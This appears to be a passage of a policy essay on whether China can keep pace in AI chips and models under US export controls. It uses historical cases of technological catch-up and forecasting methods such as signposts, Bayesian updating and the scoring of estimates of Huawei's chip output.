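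All four rivals that recovered started with something useful, such as the Oppau plant, Penney's memory of Los Alamos or the half-built works at Lanzhou, and their stocks gave them time to use it. The Afghan army had no such time in 2021, because the Taliban were attacking while its aircraft broke down. If the Taliban had waited until 2030, the army might have looked much more resilient.

A government can make up for many weaknesses by giving a project high priority. China funded its nuclear bomb during a famine, and Goodman judges that the Soviet military could have had better computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them. A cut-off is also more likely to change a project's priority than any other condition, as the German and American war programmes show. But high priority helps most when leaders can supervise the project. The Soviet Communist Party could make sure that a reactor got its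 graphite, but it could not ensure that thousands of computer centres got spare parts.

### Are modern weapons harder to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that recoveries like these have become rarer. They say that a country can copy a weapon more cheaply than it could invent one only if it can easily acquire the necessary industry and if the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions held around 1900. In 1905 the Japanese navy mostly sailed British-built warships, and by 1913 Japan had two battleships that were larger and faster than their British equivalents.

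Growing complexity has made both conditions harder to meet. A fighter aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A machine with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 has 45 billion. Most of those pairs don't interfere, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Much of the knowledge needed to make everything work together is tacit and spread across whole organisations, so a rival can't get it by stealing blueprints.

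Gilli and Gilli test this on two pairs of rivals. Imperial Germany quickly matched the British *Dreadnought* battleship despite many obstacles. China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with cyber-espionage and a global market in components. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they add that China lagged in jet engines and aerospace software as well as stealth.

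Their argument contradicted Michael Horowitz and others, who had written that specific technologies are not hard to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh debated it with them in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019).

Events since then have made the Chinese example less clear. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22. China may now have about 300 J-20s, while the United States stopped building F-22s after fewer than 200. If the J-20 is a poor copy, the Gillis are right about quality. But the twelve-year delay, though long, was not permanent, and a large fleet of slightly worse aircraft can still be dangerous. The two pairs of rivals are also a century apart and differ in many ways besides complexity.

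An American air force analysis supports the view that part of the knowledge China lacks is organisational. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports the analysis's conclusion that China credits American success to advanced technology, when the key was using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. An air force has some interest in believing this, and no war has tested the claim.

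### Chips and models

Leading AI chips have most of the features that kept Soviet computer makers from catching up. They keep improving, a competitor must make them by the million, and China has no equally good substitute. The Soviet record, like Huawei's output, is therefore evidence that China will stay behind for some years.

The Soviet outcome is a poor guide to China's. Galeev and Sastry point out that the Soviet Union never had computer companies that could compete abroad and could not recruit many foreign engineers. China has companies that export, and it has hired specialists from ASML and TSMC. Huawei's customers can complain, and it has domestic rivals competing for their business. Chinese companies and local governments have repeated at least one Soviet mistake by stockpiling AI chips inefficiently, but Beijing is trying to coordinate them better.

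Models are different, because a state could fall behind the best models and still have one good enough to attack a power grid. The capability needed for that is fixed, and a state may need only one model that has it. The Gillis' argument also offers little reassurance about theft, because stolen weights, unlike stolen blueprints, are the finished product. The Soviet bloc struggled for years to make IBM's hardware, but it ran IBM's software, and Goodman saw no effective way to have kept the software from it.

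## How can forecasters check the assumption before it fails?

In 1947, American analysts had evidence that the Soviet bomb was coming sooner than they expected, but they explained it away. RAND's planning method requires planners to decide beforehand which evidence would change their minds. Amodei's plan to keep a lead through chip controls is a good case for trying this method, because outsiders can estimate most of the quantities the plan depends on.

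### Turning the assumption into a claim

Nobody could prove the sentence "China cannot keep up without foreign chips" wrong, because it has no date and no measure. The following version could turn out to be false:

> During 2028, Chinese companies will make, import or rent less than 5% as much new AI computing power as Nvidia produces. In December 2028, the best Chinese model will be at least 18 months behind the best American one on private tests.

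Eighteen months is the midpoint of the one to two years that Amodei wanted for alignment, and the end of 2028 is somewhat later than the date by which he thought powerful AI might arrive. The 5% limit is a judgement. China's own chipmakers produce almost that share in 2026, so adding imports and rentals would make the claim false for this year. The claim is plausible for 2028 because Nvidia's output should more than quadruple by then, while the supply of Chinese memory would limit Huawei to about 1% of Nvidia's output.

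The plan depends on Chinese models falling further behind American ones. Computing power is worth tracking because it should change first, but planners also need to know well before 2028 whether the lag in models is growing. Chinese models are now three to eight months behind. If the true lag is six months, it has to grow by twelve months, to eighteen, in two years, which means Chinese developers must advance at half the American pace. At that rate, they should be about twelve months behind in December 2027. If they are still only six months behind then, the plan is failing, and planners have a year left to change it.

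### What could make the claim false

Dewar's next step is to find what could break the claim. Faster growth in Chinese memory production is an obvious possibility. Huawei could also learn to do more with less memory, and Chinese developers could get better at copying or stealing models.

American policy could also make the assumption false. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than its own annual production could otherwise provide until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would equal about three million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. According to Legis1, a congressional hearing in July 2026 brought the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China.

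The Chinese government could also concentrate its chips in one laboratory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can assemble enough computing power to match the best American ones. Even 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 would be about a million H100-equivalents. The claim could therefore hold for China's total computing power but fail for its models.

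### Signposts and warning times

The table gives four signposts. The warning levels are illustrative, and a planner with better information might choose others.

| Signpost | Latest reading | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers that CXMT starts for HBM | 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, with 30,000 forecast for the end of 2026 | 100,000 a month by the end of 2027, a year ahead of forecast |
| Share of CXMT's newest HBM that works | 20–30% in October 2026 | 50% by June 2027 |
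| H200s delivered to China | Deliveries had begun by July 2026 | One million in a year |
| Chinese lag on private tests | Up to about eight months | Under nine months in December 2027 |

A signpost is useful only if it leaves time to act. Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished AI chip, and a large training run takes about three more. An increase in wafer production therefore comes at least eight months before a better model. If analysts learn of the increase three months late, they have five months left to act. CSIS thinks the United States may discover major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen, and a delay that long would leave no warning.

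Analysts could get earlier warning by watching orders for the equipment that converts ordinary memory lines to HBM production. The machines have to arrive before production can start, and foreign suppliers know what they have sold. But orders are weaker evidence than actual output, because a factory may own good machines and still make very little with them, as the Soviet memory plant in Yerevan did.

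Dewar's main requirement is that a signpost be unambiguous and not faked by a rival. Chip prices are ambiguous. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), which pointed to scarcity. If the price fell next year, the reason could be plentiful Chinese memory or Huawei's customers buying H200s instead. Analysts would need shipment figures to tell which.

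The memory signposts support the plan for now. CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a Reuters report that only 20–30% of these chips work, compared with about 70% at the Korean market leader, SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's chips performed closer to SK Hynix's previous generation. Raising the yield from 25% to 70% would give CXMT 2.8 times as much usable memory from the same wafers. Epoch already expects better yields by 2028, so only an earlier improvement would be a warning.

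In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, yet Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 would require nearly a million stacks. Either Chinese factories make more than outsiders can see, which would be a sign of resilience, or some of Huawei's memory comes from abroad, which would be a sign of dependence.

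### Shaping and hedging

Shaping actions would keep China short of computing power. For example, Washington could stop the H200 sales or press Japan to restrict exports of the machines CXMT needs to make the vertical connections in HBM.

The last round of memory controls shows that timing matters. The United States announced them on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that Samsung shipped seven million stacks of HBM to China in that gap. A Huawei 910C needs eight stacks, so even if packaging spoiled a fifth of them, they were enough for

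7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 700,000 chips,

or nearly a year of Huawei's production. A rule that took effect on the day of its announcement would have denied Huawei most of them.

Dewar recommends finding hedging actions by imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has failed and asking what the planners would wish they had done. In one such world, it is December 2028, Chinese models are four months behind, and the United States wants more time for alignment. It would probably wish it had prepared a joint slowdown with China and a way to verify one.

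Some of those preparations take longer than the warning any signpost would give. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips able to record their own computing for inspectors would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034, too late for Amodei's plan. Inspectors in 2028 would have to use existing methods. Ansari considers cloud companies' billing records usable today, and also electricity monitoring, as a rough way to find large data centres.

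There is little evidence that this kind of planning leads to better results. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, and the US Army did.

### Scoring the forecasts of Huawei's output in 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, testified to a House subcommittee about Huawei's AI chips. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes his department's assessment that production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" chips. Kessler warned against taking comfort in that figure because China was catching up quickly.

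Others expected far more. A month earlier, an analyst at Mizuho, a Japanese bank, had forecast 700,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In September, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 and said 200,000 was significantly too low. McGuire used 400,000 as a median case and 800,000 as a very aggressive one. He called the latter double the highest public estimate, though Mizuho and SemiAnalysis had both published figures close to it.

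Epoch later estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 AI chips. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 shipped in China, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

| Forecast | When | Chips in 2025 | Epoch's estimate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 | 1.1 |
| Kessler | June 2025 | 200,000 at most | 4 or more |
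| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 1.0 |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 2.0 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 1.0 |

Mizuho's forecast deserves the most credit because it came early in the year. Epoch's agreement with SemiAnalysis is weaker support than it looks because Epoch uses SemiAnalysis data elsewhere in its model, so IDC's count is a better check.

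These figures do not all count the same thing. McGuire's chips are all 910Cs, each with two logic dies, whereas the real total included older 910Bs with one. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 910Cs and about 152,000 910Bs. Counting each 910B as half a 910C gives

653,000 + 152,000 ÷ 2 = 729,000.

By that measure, Huawei made 1.8 times McGuire's median and 9% less than the aggressive case, so the aggressive case was still much closer.

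Counting dies as chips would be a bigger mistake. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that Huawei got 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for only 1.85 million chips.

Kessler's figure of 200,000 is harder to compare because it refers to capacity. Many of Huawei's chips in 2025 contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. The figure may have been reasonable if the Commerce Department meant only what China could make from its own parts. But the statement as quoted didn't include that limit, and Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) described the figure as the number of chips Huawei would be able to make.

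### Why the conclusion survived

McGuire also forecast Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's. For 2026, the median case was one million Huawei chips and a share of under 3%, and the aggressive case was two million chips and about 4%. Epoch's current estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips and 3.8%. McGuire's median chip forecast was therefore too low in both years, but the conclusion that Huawei remained far behind has held up.

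The conclusion that Huawei could not rival Nvidia held up because the gap was so large. Huawei would have to produce about six and a half times the computing power Epoch expects in 2026 to reach even a quarter of Nvidia's output. An error as large as Kessler's would not have changed that conclusion. It would matter much more in estimating how many Chinese laboratories could each assemble 100,000 chips, because 200,000 chips are enough for two laboratories and 800,000 for eight.

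SemiAnalysis forecast 2026 less accurately than 2025. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei chips, and thought Huawei could not make even a million without more foreign memory. The forecast for Chinese HBM was good, since Epoch now expects it to supply about 240,000 chips. The predicted limit of a million was wrong partly because Huawei still had foreign memory, but mostly because it designed a chip that does not use HBM.

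That chip, the 950PR, accounts for half of Huawei's expected units in 2026. It specialises in reading a user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer, so Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues correctly predicted the HBM shortage, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models and did not predict Huawei's response.

### Updating on a signpost

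Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a signpost should change a forecast. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ *P*(evidence if it is false).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that China will exceed the 5% limit in 2028 with its own memory. The forecaster also thinks CXMT's yield has an 80% chance of reaching 50% by June 2027 if China will exceed the limit, and a 20% chance if it won't. These numbers are only illustrative.

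If CXMT reaches 50%, the odds become

(1 ÷ 9) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 4 ÷ 9,

which is a probability of 31%. If it does not, the odds become (1 ÷ 9) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 1 ÷ 36, a probability of about 3%.

An unverified announcement of a breakthrough should count for much less, because a Chinese company might make one whether or not it was true. If the probability of an announcement is 90% when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, the forecast rises only from 10% to 14%.

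Forecasters can also use this to decide when to hedge. If a hedge would save five times its cost when the assumption fails, it is worthwhile once the probability of failure passes 20%. The forecaster would therefore wait after the announcement and hedge after seeing the yield.

The result is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. Forecasters should write these down before the evidence arrives, so that it is harder to fit them to a conclusion already held. They should also avoid counting one source twice. For example, the recent reports about Huawei's prices and CXMT's yields are not fully independent, because both come from Reuters and its unnamed sources.

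### Foreign-availability assessments

Under American export law, officials test whether a control is worth keeping by asking whether the target country can get a comparable product from a source outside the United States, including one within its own borders, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. If so, the Commerce Department can lift the control.

In 1989 the department used this procedure to allow sales of a common class of personal computer to the Soviet bloc, over the Pentagon's objections. A 2015 case is closer to the present problem. After a request from the chip equipment industry, the department found that a Chinese company was making good enough plasma etchers, the machines that carve circuits into wafers, and dropped its export control on them. Etching is now one of the Chinese tool industry's strongest fields, which supports the finding. The US government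 nevertheless resumed restricting advanced etching tools for China in 2022.

Huawei's chips and CXMT's HBM would both fail the test today on quality and quantity. But the test mainly covers what a country can get now, and Amodei's plan depends on what China will have in 2028. Officials could adapt the test by asking when a comparable product will be available and repeating the assessment every six months. Two successful cases do not show how often such findings are right, and the companies that request them usually want to sell the product.

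### Checking assumptions and arguing for the rival

The CIA teaches its analysts a quicker method similar to Dewar's, called a key-assumptions check. Analysts write down a judgement and every premise it depends on, including the unstated ones. They then ask why each premise must be true and what could make it false. For the forecast of Huawei's output in 2026, one premise was that an AI chip without HBM would be of little use. Asking how Huawei might make such a chip useful could have led forecasters to the idea of using one chip to read prompts and another to write answers.

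There is little evidence that the technique improves accuracy. In 2016 Stephen Artner and colleagues at RAND found that American intelligence agencies had not systematically tested whether structured techniques like this one work. In a small pilot study, reports that used them considered a wider range of outcomes. Considering more outcomes probably helps, but this finding does not show that the reports were more accurate.

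Another check is to have a separate team argue the rival's case. CSIS does this by taking the position of a Chinese planner, who streamlines the bureaucracy, concentrates chips, hides both strengths and weaknesses, and looks for ways around the blocked technologies. Its prediction that China would concentrate chips looks right, since DeepSeek plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei chips in one data centre. But CSIS projected 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together, about 45% more than SemiAnalysis later counted. It also repeated claims that Huawei was aiming for EUV production of 5 nm chips by 2026, but China's EUV prototype had not made a working chip by the end of 2025.

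A team assigned to look for a rival's strengths can overestimate them. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its view of Soviet forces. Team B expected the Soviets to have about 500 of a new bomber by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It also treated the lack of evidence for a new way of detecting submarines as a sign that the Soviets might have hidden one.

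In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who really disagreed with a group improved its thinking more than people assigned to play devil's advocate. A government may therefore get a better case for Chinese resilience by asking analysts who believe it than by assigning someone to argue it. It should score those analysts' forecasts like everyone else's.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

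Officials choosing a policy need to know how far behind China would be with and without it. They can ask forecasters to estimate the gap if Congress bans H200 sales and if it does not. The difference between the two estimates can be a badly misleading measure of the ban's effect.

Suppose that China is equally likely to be surging, with a lag of four months, or struggling, with a lag of eight. A ban would add three months in either case. Congress worries more about a surge, so it passes the ban in 80% of surges but only 20% of struggles. The average lags are then

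0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 11 = 7.8 months with a ban, and

0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2 months without one.

Forecasters who understood everything perfectly would report a difference of 0.6 months, a fifth of the true effect. Officials can reduce this understatement by asking separately about the cases where China surges and where it struggles, or by asking just before the vote, when everybody knows how China is doing.

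Such forecasts are also hard to score, because Congress either passes the ban or does not, so one of the two numbers can never be checked against a result. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 if there was no smuggling. Epoch thinks there was some smuggling, so strictly speaking the prediction was never tested. But Epoch attributes only about 80,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips directly to memory smuggled that year, too few to explain an error of this size.

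Good evidence supports ordinary forecasting tournaments. The US intelligence community funded a series of them from 2011 to 2015, and accuracy improved when forecasters had some training in probability, worked in teams and got regular scores. But most of the questions concerned events less than a year away. There is much less evidence on forecasts several years ahead, and even less on forecasts that depend on a policy.

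### Underrating and overrating a rival

Forecasters who underrate a rival often treat its effort as fixed. Groves did so with Stalin, and McGuire nearly did the same in the median case, which used the top of the range that sources gave for Huawei's production plans. A rival that loses a supply will usually spend more, redesign its products or accept worse ones. Forecasters should therefore make separate estimates for the rival's present effort and for the effort it might make after a cut-off.

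Forecasters can also mistake present dependence for permanent dependence. Patel and colleagues wrote that China had no domestic AI chip industry without foreign HBM, and in 2025 that was nearly true. A year later, two-thirds of Huawei's units probably used Chinese memory of some kind, although most of those chips are weak. Dating every claim of dependence would make this mistake easier to notice.

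CSIS points to a third problem: analysts rarely define what would count as success for the controls. They measure what is easy to count, and declare the controls a success or a failure each time a new chip appears. For example, Huawei's 800,000 chips contradicted any forecast of 200,000, but were consistent with the claim that Huawei would stay below a tenth of Nvidia's computing power.

Overestimating a rival can do as much harm as underestimating it. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Analysts had worked out what Soviet factories could build at full effort, but many readers took this as a forecast of what they would build. Soviet leaders encouraged American fears by boasting about their missile factories, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". In September 1961, after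 satellites had photographed much of the country, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but Kennedy had already sped up American missile production.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. The analysts had underestimated Iraq before the Gulf War and did not want to do so again. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the analysts had attributed the lack of evidence to Iraqi deception.

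By Bayes' rule, if finding a secret factory would raise the probability of a weapons programme, a thorough search that finds nothing must lower it, though perhaps only slightly if the rival hides things well. Likewise, CSIS's warning about Chinese secrecy is a good reason to adjust a forecast slowly when no evidence of a breakthrough appears, but not to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of one.

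Overestimating Huawei may already have affected American policy. McGuire reports that the United States approved H200 sales partly because officials feared Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, which made the controls seem less effective. If that fear was exaggerated, it led the United States to sell China computing power that Huawei could not have supplied for years.
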